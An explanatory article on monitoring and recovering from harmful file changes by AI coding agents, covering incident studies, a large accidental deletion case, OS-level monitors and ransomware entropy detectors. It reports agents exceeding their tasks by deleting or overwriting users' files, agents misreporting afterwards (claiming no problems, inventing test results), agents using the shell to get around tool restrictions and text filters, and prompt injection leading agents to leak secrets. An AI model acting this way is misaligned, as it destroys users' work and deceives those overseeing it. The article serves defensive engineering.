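# Detecting and Undoing Harmful File Writes by AI Agents

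## How agents change files and how the changes do harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, such as reading a file, editing it and running a test, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on the user's computer. They create, overwrite, rename and delete files with the user's privileges, and some of those changes destroy work that the user never meant the agent to touch.

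Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Ransomware detectors measure how fast a program changes files and check whether the new contents look random. Security engineers could use the same detectors on agents, but agents' behavior varies more than ransomware's. An agent may spend an hour on one page of documentation and then rebuild a folder of fifty thousand files, both at the user's request. How well these detectors work on agents depends on what harmful changes look like and how they happen.

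### From prompt to disk

A session starts when a user opens an agent in a project folder and types a request, such as to rename a function throughout the code, and it lasts until the work ends. The language model can only take in and return text, so the program around it, called the harness (Claude Code or Codex, for example), acts on the files. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools, and the model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness carries out the call, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and sends the result back to the model, which issues the next call. A session may include hundreds of these rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study by operating-systems researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research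 and Iowa State University.

Agents change files through built-in tools and through the shell. A built-in tool is a file operation that the harness implements, such as "replace this string in this file". The harness's own code opens the file, so it has the path before anything changes and can refuse a write outside the project. The shell tool runs any command the agent writes. If the agent makes the same replacement with `sed -i`, a standard Unix command that edits files in place, the harness has only the text of the command, from which it is hard to predict what will change on disk. Agents still need the shell to run compilers, test suites and package managers, because built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations.

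Both routes end in system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, write, rename or delete a file. The operating system carries out the request if the user's account has permission. Nothing in the request marks it as the agent's rather than the user's. One shell command can also start a program that starts twenty others, each making its own system calls, so a single tool call may change one file or a hundred thousand.

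The harm often comes from a small detail of a system call. Opening an existing file with the "truncate" option empties it before the program writes anything new, so a crash at that point loses both the old text and the new. Renaming a file to a name already in use replaces whatever had that name. Deleting a file frees its space for reuse. Ordinary filesystems aren't designed to preserve the old contents in any of these cases.

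### Keeping the old contents

Copy-on-write is the basic technique for keeping old versions of files. It leaves the original data in place and puts changes in a new copy. If a program changes one line of `prices.csv`, an ordinary filesystem writes the new line over the old one, while a copy-on-write filesystem writes the changed part to a free spot on the disk and keeps the old version for as long as something still refers to it.

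A snapshot is a saved state of a set of files that a user can restore later. If a user takes a snapshot of a folder at 10:00 and a command deletes fifty files at 10:05, restoring the snapshot brings back all fifty but also discards anything good the agent wrote in those five minutes.

An overlay is a filesystem view that combines a read-only base with a writable layer that stores every change. If an agent working inside an overlay deletes `notes.txt`, the writable layer records the deletion and hides the file from the agent, but the real `notes.txt` remains. Afterward, the user either applies the changes to the real files (a commit) or discards them (an abort).

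Many developers already have something like snapshots in Git, the standard program for keeping the history of source code. Zhong and colleagues point out two weaknesses that matter with agents. Git saves only the files the user has told it to track, and it normally stores the saved versions inside the project, in a folder named `.git` that the agent can delete like any other.

### What users have reported

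Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues accounted for 205 of them. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified the reports as 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack path, and 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws without a demonstrated effect.

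The researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so they could compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. For the other 190 reports, they corrected the agent's labels instead of labelling from scratch.

The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes reports where the relevant fact was unknown. Writes account for 44%. In these, agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes, or overwrote real data with generated data. Deletions account for 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys for 17%. Some incidents combine operations. *Don't let AI agents YOLO your files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, describes an agent that copied iCloud stubs,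 the small stand-ins for files whose contents are in Apple's cloud, over the original documents and then deleted them. The user lost 110 legal documents from a divorce.

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). A monitor that watches only the project folder would have missed all the harm outside it. Confining the agent to that folder isn't an easy solution, because legitimate work often needs files elsewhere. For example, programs read configuration files in the home directory, and package managers write to folders that all projects share.

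Asking the agent what happened is an unreliable way to detect harm. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Right after erasing a file, one agent stated that no problems had occurred. In 21% the agent acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it made false claims, including invented test results and recovery steps. Users noticed harm more reliably, with 83% noticing at once, 10% only later and 8% not at all.

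Files could not be fully recovered in 40% of the cases with a known outcome: 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss, for example of work not yet saved to Git. Another 31% were easy to repair, often with a single Git command, and 29% took substantial effort.

The study is good evidence that certain kinds of harm occur but weak evidence of how common each kind is, because its sample consists of public complaints and published flaws. Nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the study cannot be used to work out how often sessions end in harm. The selection probably skews the percentages too. Users who recover a file within seconds have little reason to post about it, which would make 40% too high as a share of all harmful changes. Silent damage is probably underrepresented because users cannot report what they don't notice, and the 8% of cases that users never noticed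 are in the sample because security researchers wrote them up. The counts of 97 reports on Claude Code and 61 on Codex cannot be used to rank the two products, since both depend on how many people use each one and where they complain.

### 55,550 files in 103 seconds

A case from September 2026, too late for that collection, involves most of the difficulties. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a live project, software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs and had told the agent to copy the relevant files, make and test the repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding the "mirror", a set of copied files used for testing.

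Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, counts 7,332 ordinary files and 614 directory junctions in the mirror. A junction is an entry in the Windows filesystem that looks and opens like a folder but leads to a different folder on the same computer. In this mirror, the junctions led back to the developer's live working files rather than to copies. If `mirror\data` is a junction to `project\data`, then listing the first shows the files of the second, and deleting `mirror\data\2019.csv` deletes `project\data\2019.csv`, because they are the same file. Removing the junction itself is harmless because it removes only the pointer.

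The project's script, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script to delete the old mirror first, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The new script had a guard against following links, but press accounts differ on how it failed. According to Centrum.cz, the guard checked for symbolic links, another kind of pointer, so junctions passed the check. According to TechRadar and Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a report on a Russian security site, the script spared the junctions themselves but then went into the folders nested beneath them. In both accounts, the script left the mirror and deleted files in the live project.

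The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The run took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second. The developer had wanted to delete 7,332 of the files, which belonged to the old mirror, but by his hand count the other 48,218, about 87%, were live. The agent then told him, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something," but Antipov notes that the script had already finished by then.

The developer could not recover the files from Git, because the script had also deleted the `objects`, `refs` and `logs` folders inside the project's `.git` folder. The `objects` folder stores the contents of every saved version, and the other two hold the names and the log of the points in the history to which a user can return. Git's index survived, but it held only a list of 7,221 file paths, without the files' contents. The developer admitted to having no current copy on GitHub or any other remote server.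 Even an intact `objects` folder might not have been enough to restore everything. If the index was complete, Git was tracking 7,221 files, while the script had deleted 48,218 live ones, although an unknown number of those were Git's own internal files.

All of this rests on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The news reports only retell the post, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss. The total of 55,550 comes from the script's log as the developer presented it, while 48,218 is the developer's own attribution. But the mechanism is ordinary, since cleanup scripts were accidentally deleting files through links long before agents wrote such scripts.

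The good and bad deletions in this case were very alike, which makes it hard to design a detector that separates them. The same script made all of them within the same two minutes, using the same kind of system call. A detector could not have separated the 7,332 from the 48,218 by speed alone. The two groups differed in where the files actually were and whether other copies of them existed.

### Mistakes, injected instructions and hidden side effects

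The mirror deletion was the agent's mistake. The request was legitimate, no attacker was involved, and the agent wrote a script that did something other than what the developer wanted. Such mistakes are common. Zhong and colleagues count wrong actions by the model as a cause in 130 of the 290 reports, though a report can fall under several categories. In 76, the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it went beyond the task, as when an agent asked to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. In 27, it used a tool incorrectly.

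Cleanup commands appear in several reports of harmful deletions. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a delete command from a Claude Code session that named three project folders and then `~/`, the shorthand for the user's entire home directory. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), traced a handful of deletions in Codex mostly to sessions with full access and no sandbox, a restriction on which files commands can reach. The model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user suspects that a delete command lost its last argument while passing through two command interpreters and so ran on the whole workspace instead of a test folder. The user inferred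 this from a command that timed out after about 14 seconds, and nobody has demonstrated it.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case that began as a safety measure. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, wanted a script that would confine each agent to its own temporary folder and clear the folder afterwards. The agent tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as a dangerous target, and it did. But the test's cleanup step reused the same variable and deleted the home directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late, but he recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other leftovers. These cases were routine deletions aimed at the wrong folder. Unlike ransomware, which deliberately encrypts files, they left no encrypted copies that a key could unlock.

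Prompt injection differs in that someone intends the harm. The model receives the user's request and whatever it reads as one body of text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, a project file or a GitHub issue. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection in 21 reports. In some, the agent leaked secrets, and in one it gave the attacker lasting access to the machine. Like a ransomware operator, the attacker intends harm, but they don't need to install a program because the harness and shell that the user started can make the harmful changes.

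A command can also have side effects that neither the user nor the model could have predicted from its text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program. If the project depends on a malicious library, that library's build script can read the user's private login key and change the user's shell configuration while the compilation proceeds as normal. The attacker's code doesn't need to include instructions for the model, which has chosen the right command for the task. Asking for approval does little good, because the prompt displays a command that the user has approved many times before. The study doesn't count hidden side effects separately, but the closest figure is the 31 reports in which an approval prompt gave the user too little information. In one of them, approving `python3 setup.py` authorised whatever code the file contained.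 Unlike a ransomware process, which does little besides damage, a build with a hidden side effect may write thousands of files that the user wants in the same run as one that the user would have refused.

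## Record every change and who made it

A Codex user on Windows used the free space on a drive to estimate how much data had been lost. According to the user's post, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, drive D: had about 180 GB free two days before a session in which Codex was moving source code there, and 420 GB free afterwards. The user blames the agent for the missing 240 GB. The timing makes this plausible, but the post doesn't include a list of the deleted files or the command that deleted them. A monitor that records each change as it happens would provide the list and identify the program that made each change.

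### Why the command text is a poor record

Harnesses already have the text of every command, but different commands can have the same effect. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents could use the shell tool to get around the rules on built-in tools. An agent blocked from reading a file could print it with `cat`, and one blocked from deleting a file could run `rm`.

Many harnesses therefore also filter shell commands by their text. A filter that forbids `rm` still lets through `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`. Codex ships 120 filter rules in 4,700 lines of code, but no list of rules can be complete, because an agent can always write a new program that deletes files. Zhong and colleagues list 52 reports, some possibly among the 77, in which a text filter failed because it ignored the command's effect. Both counts cover all 290 reports, including flaws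 without a demonstrated effect, so they don't show how many users lost files.

The same command can also have different effects depending on the shell's state. In another of the reports, a user interrupted Claude Code, which left its shell in the wrong folder. The next `rm -rf *` ran in the project's main folder instead of a build subfolder. The damage from the redefined `$HOME` that Willison reported similarly depended on the variable's value when the command ran.

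Sometimes the target doesn't appear in the command. The bug report *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning* describes a user of the code editor Cursor who asked its agent for a zip archive of a starter project. The agent ran a packaging script it had written, using a command that included the script's name, the starter folder and a version number. But the script's default output folder was the one where the user kept daily notes, and the script deleted that folder, including `.git`, before copying anything into it.

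The command's output can mislead too. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, another Cursor user describes a delete command that reached the root of the D: drive. The user suspects that a backslash before the closing quotation mark broke the path. The command ran in quiet mode, which prints only failures, so the output listed only files that had not been deleted. The agent treated the errors as a harmless cleanup problem, although they included paths outside the target folder.

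### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can instead record file operations at any of several points between the harness and the disk. The point nearest the agent is a hook, a program the harness runs before each tool call. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini support hooks. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments, including the file path for a built-in edit. For a shell command, it receives only the command's text, so it misses whatever the command does after it starts. Checkpoints that a harness takes only before built-in edits miss shell changes for the same reason.

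Linux can notify a program when files change. Its older service, inotify, reports the file's name and the kind of change, but not which process made it. A monitor needs a separate inotify watch for each folder and can miss files that appear in a new subfolder before it adds a watch there. A newer service, fanotify, can cover a whole filesystem and also reports the process's ID. Neither service reports a file's old contents or edits that a program makes by mapping the file into memory. Both drop events if the monitor falls behind. By default, inotify's queue holds 16,384 events, so at the 540 deletions a second of the mirror case, a monitor that stopped reading would start losing events after about 30 seconds.

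The Linux audit system, whose background program is auditd, logs system calls that match chosen rules. An entry includes the call and its result, the process and its parent, the user account, and the file paths, but not the file's contents.

Another Linux mechanism, eBPF, lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks that they are safe, then runs them at chosen points, such as the start of a system call or a new process. The programs can discard irrelevant events immediately, which keeps overhead down. The events they miss depend on where the administrator attaches them. For example, a program can use the Linux interface io_uring to queue many reads and writes without making the usual system call for each, so a monitor that watches only those calls misses the queued writes. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026)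 describes a monitor for agents that blocks io_uring for this reason.

On Windows, security products use a minifilter, a driver that the operating system calls before and after file operations. The driver receives each operation along with the process that requested it, and can save the old contents before letting a write proceed. Memory-mapped changes are also hard to trace to a process here, because Windows may write them to disk later from one of its own processes. On macOS, the Endpoint Security interface gives approved programs similar events without requiring them to run in the kernel. These programs can block a file from being opened, moved or deleted, but they are only notified of individual writes, so to prevent a write they have to block the file from being opened.

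A filesystem layered over the real one gives the most complete view of file operations because it carries out each operation itself. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, handles every file access by commands that run inside it, and it can pause an access until the user answers a question about that path. It misses changes made by a service that was already running outside the layer, even if the agent requested them.

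| Observation point | Can it stop a change? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harness hook | Yes, by refusing the whole tool call | Separate setup for each harness |
| inotify | No | One watch per folder |
| fanotify | Only by refusing to open the file, not a deletion or renaming | Administrator rights, and a delay at each open it controls |
| Audit log | No | Large logs, and slowdowns or lost entries under load |
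| eBPF | Only from the kernel's security hooks | Administrator rights, and upkeep across kernel versions |
| Windows minifilter | Yes | A signed kernel driver, in which a bug can crash the computer |
| macOS Endpoint Security | Opening, renaming and deleting, but not individual writes | Apple's approval, and a deadline for each answer |
| Layered filesystem | Yes | From almost nothing to most of the write speed |

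The range in the last row comes from a test by Zhong and colleagues on a 1 GB file. Sequential writes through YoloFS, which runs in the kernel, were 2% slower than on the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath. They were 85% slower through BranchFS, a research filesystem that runs outside the kernel.

No row in the table records both a tool call and its effects. The hook records the call, and the points closer to the disk record the effects. A useful monitor needs the hook, at least one of the other points, and a way to connect their records.

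### From a write to a tool call

Suppose an agent's tool call runs `make test`, which starts a Python script that runs `rm` on `prices.csv`. The monitor has to trace the deletion back to that tool call.

The monitor first records which process made each change. A deletion call includes a path, but a write call usually includes only a number that stands for an open file, so the monitor has to remember which path the process opened under that number. It should also store the process's start time, because operating systems reuse process IDs. If a file was deleted with `rm`, this record identifies `rm` but not who ran it.

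The monitor also records each new process and its parent as soon as the process starts, because when a parent exits, Linux assigns its surviving children to another process and the original link disappears. Sistla and colleagues follow the system calls that create processes and store two names with each change: the actor, which is the program that made the change, and the origin, which is the program that invoked the actor. Here the actor is `rm` and the origin is the Python script.

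Tracing the parent processes upward leads through `make` and the shell to the harness, which identifies the session. Running each session in its own control group, a Linux grouping of processes, is more reliable because child processes inherit the group and stay in it after their parent exits.

The operating system doesn't track tool calls, so the harness has to supply the information that links a file change to one. A hook can start each shell command through a small wrapper program that saves the tool call's identifier with its own process number. Every process descended from the wrapper then belongs to that call. When a built-in tool edits a file, the harness's own process makes the change, so the monitor has to match the path and time of the write to the hook's record. Two simultaneous edits to the same file can make that match uncertain.

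Background processes make it harder to trace a change to the tool call that caused it. If the agent starts a development server in one call and the server rewrites a cache ten minutes later, the parent links lead to the call that started the server, but the cause may be a request the agent sent in a later call. Tracing may also have ended by then. Sistla and colleagues trace each command with strace, a standard debugging tool, and stop tracing when the foreground command exits. Their monitor pauses any processes still running, then resumes or ends them according to its policy. They report that strace slowed their experiments considerably and suggest eBPF as a faster replacement.

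An agent can also change files through daemons, the long-running services that usually start with the computer. For example, it can ask the Docker daemon, which runs software in containers, to start a container that deletes a folder. The daemon isn't a descendant of the harness, so the process tree doesn't connect the deletion to the session. Changes made through scheduled jobs and databases are hard to trace for the same reason. The monitor can record that the agent's process contacted the daemon shortly before the deletion, but this is only circumstantial evidence if other programs use the same daemon. Sistla and colleagues can block background processes, scheduled jobs and database connections. This prevents the untraceable changes, but many web projects need a running server and a database to pass their tests.

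### What attribution can and cannot establish

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), Chen, Denis and colleagues tested how completely Linux can record and attribute an agent's changes. They studied self-state, meaning the memory, instruction and configuration files that shape an agent's later behavior. They collected data from inotify, fanotify, auditd, eBPF and Sysdig, a tool that captures system calls. No single source identified everything they needed, so they merged all but inotify into one graph of processes, files and operations. They used inotify as an independent check on the order of events and on lost data.

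The first test covered four operations (writing, renaming, deleting and changing permissions) on each of four kinds of self-state file. The merged graph contained all 16 operations. This is good evidence that the combined sources record these operations, but it doesn't establish that any one source would have recorded them all.

The study also does not show how well the recording would cope with many changes in a short time. Chen and colleagues included a run in the main study only if no source had reported lost events, so the included runs cannot be used to estimate how often losses occur. Each agent also had less than one processor core, and each virtual machine recorded one run at a time. A large build, or a script that deletes 540 files a second, would be a much harder test.

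The second test paired each of 21 attack runs, in which planted text had led the agent to change its self-state, with a clean run that had the same task, starting files and model settings. In all 42 runs, the researchers could name the changed file and trace the change to the agent's processes. This identifies the agent that made a change, but not the tool call.

They also looked for a link between reading the planted text and writing the file. In 13 pairs, the text arrived in a file, so the operating system could record the agent reading it. A link from that read to the later write appeared in 12 of the 13 attack runs and in all 13 matching clean runs, so an alarm based on this link would have flagged all of those clean runs. In the other eight pairs, the text came from a user message or the network, so there was no file read to link to the write.

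Recording who made a change does not distinguish harmful writes from legitimate ones, because the same agent makes both with the same permissions. Chen and colleagues formalize this limit by defining π(*x*) as everything a detector receives about an operation *x*, such as the account, the file, the kind of operation and the change in size. If a harmful operation *a* and a legitimate operation *b* satisfy π(*a*) = π(*b*), the detector must classify both the same way, whatever rule it uses. This helps explain why their detectors still raised alarms on between 3 and 58 of 60 ordinary runs, even with such complete records.

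More data helps only when it makes π(*a*) and π(*b*) different. In the mirror deletion, the path could have made them different, but only if the monitor had resolved the junctions first.

### A minimal event record

A record of one file's deletion in the mirror case could look like this. The values are illustrative because the press accounts don't give details for individual files.

| Field | Value |
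|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:37.418 |
| Session | Session 7c1e, tool call 58 |
| Process | `python.exe`, number 9144, started at 14:01:52 by `powershell.exe`, a child of the harness |
| Operation | Delete, successful |
| Path after resolving links | `project\data\2019.csv` (requested as `mirror\data\2019.csv`) |
| Size before and after | 1,204,551 bytes before, no file after |
| Content hash | SHA-256 value beginning `9f2c` before, none after |

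The monitor has to resolve the path when the operation happens, since the script might delete the junction a moment later. Recording the requested path as well makes the mismatch easy to find. The Codex user who lost 240 GB had mapped the Downloads folder on C: to drive D:, so a rule that protected only the C: path as text would not have matched a deletion in `D:\Downloads`. Containers need extra care because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an overlay can change how the path a monitor observes relates to the underlying file.

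A content hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash almost certainly have the same contents. The monitor needs a hash from before the deletion, because by the time a notification or audit entry arrives, the file can no longer be read. Hashing each file just before it is deleted would mean reading the whole file. At 540 files a second and an average size of 1 MB, that is 540 MB a second. Saving hashes whenever the system takes a snapshot, and recomputing one only if the file has changed since, requires less reading. The monitor can then look up the deleted file's hash among the backups to check whether a copy of its contents still exists.

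## Compute write-rate and entropy signals as ransomware detectors do

Ransomware detectors can rely on the speed of changes and the randomness of new contents because ransomware has little choice about what it does to files. Scaife, Carter and colleagues point out in *CryptoLock (and Drop It)* that it must read the original data, write an encrypted version and remove the original. It also has to do this to many files, since most victims wouldn't pay to recover only a few, and it has to work fast, before the user notices and turns the computer off. Write rate measures the speed and scale of an attack, and entropy rises when files are encrypted. File type changes and deletions are signs that the originals are disappearing.

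### Write rate over a sliding window

The write rate of a process at time *t* is

R(*t*) = n(*t*) / W

where n(*t*) is the number of files that the process created, changed, renamed or deleted in the last W seconds. Those W seconds form a sliding window, which moves forward with the clock so that old changes drop out of it. The detector raises an alarm when R(*t*) exceeds a threshold θ. It should count each file only once per window. Otherwise a program that adds a thousand lines to one log would look like a program that changed a thousand files. A second rate, in bytes, covers the opposite case of a program that overwrites one huge database.

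A longer window delays the alarm, so more files change before it goes off. If a process suddenly starts changing files faster than θ, the alarm comes after about θ × W changes, whatever the speed. With a threshold of 50 files a second, the script that deleted 540 files a second in the mirror case would have set off an alarm after 50 deletions (0.09 seconds) with a one-second window and after 500 deletions (0.93 seconds) with a ten-second window.

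A short window causes more false alarms. A program that unpacks 60 files in half a second and then stops has a rate of 60 files a second over a one-second window, which is above the threshold, but only 6 a second over a ten-second window. If changes arrive independently at an average of μ a second, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(μ/W), so a window four times as long halves the noise. Real programs write in bursts, which makes short windows even noisier. A detector can run two windows at once, with one alarm at 100 files in a second and another at 300 files in a minute, for example. No rate threshold will catch slow damage, such as a script that empties one file a minute all night.

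### Entropy of a block of bytes

Entropy measures how evenly the 256 possible byte values are spread. If p_i is the share of bytes that have the value *i*, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where the sum runs over all 256 values, and values that don't occur add nothing. The eight bytes `aaaabbcd` make a small example. The letter `a` has a share of 1/2, `b` has 1/4, and `c` and `d` have 1/8 each. The values of −log₂ p_i are 1, 2, 3 and 3, so H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per byte.

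A file that repeats one byte value scores 0, and a file in which all 256 values are equally common scores 8. Plain English text usually scores between 4 and 5. Good encryption makes every byte value about equally common, so large encrypted files score almost exactly 8. The order of the bytes has no effect on H, so a file that counts from 0 to 255 over and over also scores 8, even though its next byte is easy to predict.

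Short blocks score lower, even if they are perfectly random. The eight bytes in the example could not have scored more than 3, because they have at most eight different values. In a longer block, some values still occur more often than others by chance, which lowers the score. For a random block of N bytes, the average shortfall from the maximum of 8 bits is about 255 / (2N ln 2) bits, a standard approximation that is good for large blocks but poor for very small ones.

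| Size of random block | Entropy from the approximation | Average entropy, calculated directly |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 5.13 | 5.77 |
| 512 bytes | 7.64 | 7.59 |
| 4,096 bytes | 7.955 | 7.955 |
| 65,536 bytes | 7.997 | 7.997 |

One threshold therefore cannot work for all write sizes. A threshold of 7.9 would catch encrypted data in writes of 4,096 bytes but miss it in writes of 512 bytes. Lowering the threshold to 7.5 would catch both, but would also flag large writes of ordinary data that score 7.6. A detector can use a separate threshold for each size or give small writes less weight.

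Scaife and colleagues' ransomware detector, CryptoDrop, uses a weighted average of the entropy of a process's writes, because ransomware often leaves a short payment note in every folder and these low-entropy notes pulled a simple average down. Each write's weight is its size in bytes multiplied by its rounded entropy and by 0.125. Suppose a process writes 100,000 encrypted bytes with an entropy of 8.0 and a 1,000-byte note with an entropy of 4.2. The simple average is 6.1. The weights are 100,000 and 500, so the weighted average is 7.98.

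### Compressed data looks encrypted

Compression removes repeated patterns from data, leaving byte values nearly evenly distributed. Many everyday files are compressed, including JPEG photos, MP3 music and current Word documents. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2021) measured the entropy of 10,000 file fragments. In blocks of 2,048 bytes, the entropy range for encrypted data overlapped with the ranges for zip, rar, JPEG and MP3 files. Of the formats plotted, only PNG images were clearly separable from encrypted data. A program that can read a whole zip file could recognise it by its internal layout, but a detector that examines single writes often has only a fragment from the middle.

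The chi-square test measures the same unevenness on a better scale. For a block of N bytes, it compares the number of times each value occurs, N_i, with the N/256 times expected of random data:

χ² = Σ (N_i − N/256)² / (N/256)

For random data, χ² averages 255 with a standard deviation of about 23 at any block size, so a chi-square test, unlike an entropy test, doesn't need a different threshold for each size. The entropy of a nearly random block is roughly 8 − χ² / (2N ln 2), and setting χ² to 255 gives the shortfall in the table.

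The χ² test also makes small differences easier to judge. Suppose a compressed block of 4,096 bytes has a χ² of 350. Its entropy is about 7.938 bits per byte, only 0.017 below the average for random data, but its χ² is four standard deviations above the random average. In a 512-byte block with an equally uneven underlying byte distribution, the expected excess over that average falls from 95 to about 12, or half a standard deviation. Chance variation would usually hide a difference that small, and changing the threshold would not fix this.

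Other tests also use the order of the data. A suite of 15 tests from NIST, the US standards agency, checks random-number generators for features such as unusually long runs of identical bits. *Comparison of Entropy Calculation Methods for Ransomware Encrypted File Identification* (Davies, Macfarlane and Buchanan, 2022) started with 53 tests of randomness, including that suite. To stay in the study, a test had to run in a reasonable time and recognise more than 80% of the encrypted files. Only 11 went on to the main trial on over 270,000 files.

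De Gaspari and colleagues trained a neural network called EnCoD on the full distribution of byte values instead of reducing it to one number. Across 16 file types, its accuracy rose from about 82% on 512-byte fragments to about 92% on 8 KB fragments. At 8 KB, it distinguished encrypted data from zip or gzip archives with up to 94% accuracy, and from formats such as PDF and JPEG, which have more recognisable structure, with up to 100%.

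These accuracies are too low to raise an alarm on a single fragment. A 10 MB zip file contains about 1,280 fragments of 8 KB, so a classifier with a 6% error rate on zip data would label about 77 of them as encrypted. A detector has to combine results from many fragments, and mistakes on the same kind of file may not cancel out. Even a perfect classifier would establish only that the data is encrypted, which is true both when a password manager saves its database and when ransomware encrypts a spreadsheet.

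### Comparing contents before and after

Many detectors use the change in entropy, ΔH = H_after − H_before, because an alarm based on absolute entropy, the score of the new contents alone, would go off whenever someone saved a photo. Replacing one JPEG with another gives a ΔH near 0, while encrypting a text file gives a ΔH of 3 or more. *UNVEIL*, by Kharraz, Arshad and colleagues, describes how the ransomware CryptoWall read a 4,096-byte block with an entropy of 5.21 and wrote it back with an entropy of 7.04. A threshold set near 7.955, the entropy expected of random data, would have missed this write, but the rise of 1.83 bits is easy to detect.

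Encryption raises a file's entropy less when the file starts out close to random. Ineza, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware*, encrypted files in steps and tracked their entropy. In older Excel files, it rose by about 0.35 bits for each tenth of the file they encrypted, or roughly 3.5 bits in all. In MP4 videos, it rose by 0.0036 bits per tenth, or about 0.04 in all. CryptoDrop treats a rise of 0.1 bits as suspicious, so a process that encrypted only MP4 videos would probably not trigger this signal.

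A detector can't compare a file's contents before and after a change if the file is new or has been deleted. CryptoDrop handles new files by comparing the weighted average entropy of everything a process has written with that of everything it has read. This works even if ransomware reads one file and writes the encrypted version to another, and the detector doesn't have to keep old copies.

But the comparison can go wrong if reads and writes differ in size. For example, a harmless program might copy a zip file by reading 512 bytes at a time and writing 4,096. If the compressed data is almost random, the measured entropy is about 7.59 bits per byte for the reads and 7.955 for the writes, even though the contents are identical. This apparent rise of 0.36 bits is well above CryptoDrop's threshold. Measuring reads and writes in blocks of equal size would remove the difference.

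### UNVEIL and repeated access patterns

UNVEIL, published in 2016, analyses suspected malware in a laboratory. Kharraz and colleagues run each sample for 20 minutes in a resettable virtual machine filled with realistic documents, photos and archives. A minifilter driver records every file operation. UNVEIL sorts these records by file and looks for the same sequence of operations on one file after another. In that sequence, the malware may overwrite the original with encrypted data, write a new encrypted file and delete the original, or write a new encrypted file and then overwrite the original before deleting it.

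The repetition matters because normal programs produce some of the same sequences. PowerPoint reads and overwrites a presentation when the user adds a picture, but usually one file at a time. A compression program writes each archive as a new high-entropy file but keeps the originals by default. UNVEIL records entropy, but Kharraz and colleagues state that detection uses only the access pattern. They used entropy to check the results. Ineza and colleagues, however, describe a rise in entropy as part of the detection.

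The first test used 2,121 working ransomware samples, 149 harmless programs and 384 samples of other malware. Only 319 of the ransomware samples belonged to families that the researchers classified as file-encrypting. The other 1,802 were screen lockers, which block access to the computer. UNVEIL detects screen lockers by comparing screenshots, and the researchers used this test to set the threshold for that comparison.

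The main test of UNVEIL used 148,223 malware samples collected between May 2015 and February 2016, and UNVEIL labelled 13,637 of them as ransomware. Kharraz and colleagues report a detection rate of 96.3% and no false positives, and the misses they found were all screen lockers. Nobody had labelled the samples in advance, so the researchers checked the detections by hand. For file-encrypting ransomware, they examined what each sample had done to the first five user files.

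The absence of false positives is weak evidence that UNVEIL would avoid them on a computer in normal use. Kharraz and colleagues note that most harmless programs would exit or wait for instructions in its virtual machine, because nobody is there to choose a file or click a button. They also assume that compression and encryption programs keep the original files, and concede that a user who turned on automatic deletion could cause a false positive. The study does not report how many files were lost before detection, since every file in the virtual machine was expendable.

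### CryptoDrop and files lost before an alarm

CryptoDrop, also from 2016, runs on the user's computer and tries to stop an attack in progress. Its Windows driver watches the user's document folders and adds points to a process's score each time the process does something suspicious. When the score reaches a threshold, CryptoDrop pauses the process's access to the disk and asks the user whether to let it continue.

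CryptoDrop relies mainly on three signals: a rise in entropy, a change of file type, and a loss of similarity between the old and new versions of a file. It recognises file types from characteristic bytes, such as those that mark a PDF. It measures similarity with sdhash, a hash that, unlike SHA-256, gives similar results for similar files. A score of 100 means two files are very probably related, and a score near 0 means they have no more in common than two blocks of random data. If a process triggers all three signals, CryptoDrop adds points and lowers the threshold for that process.

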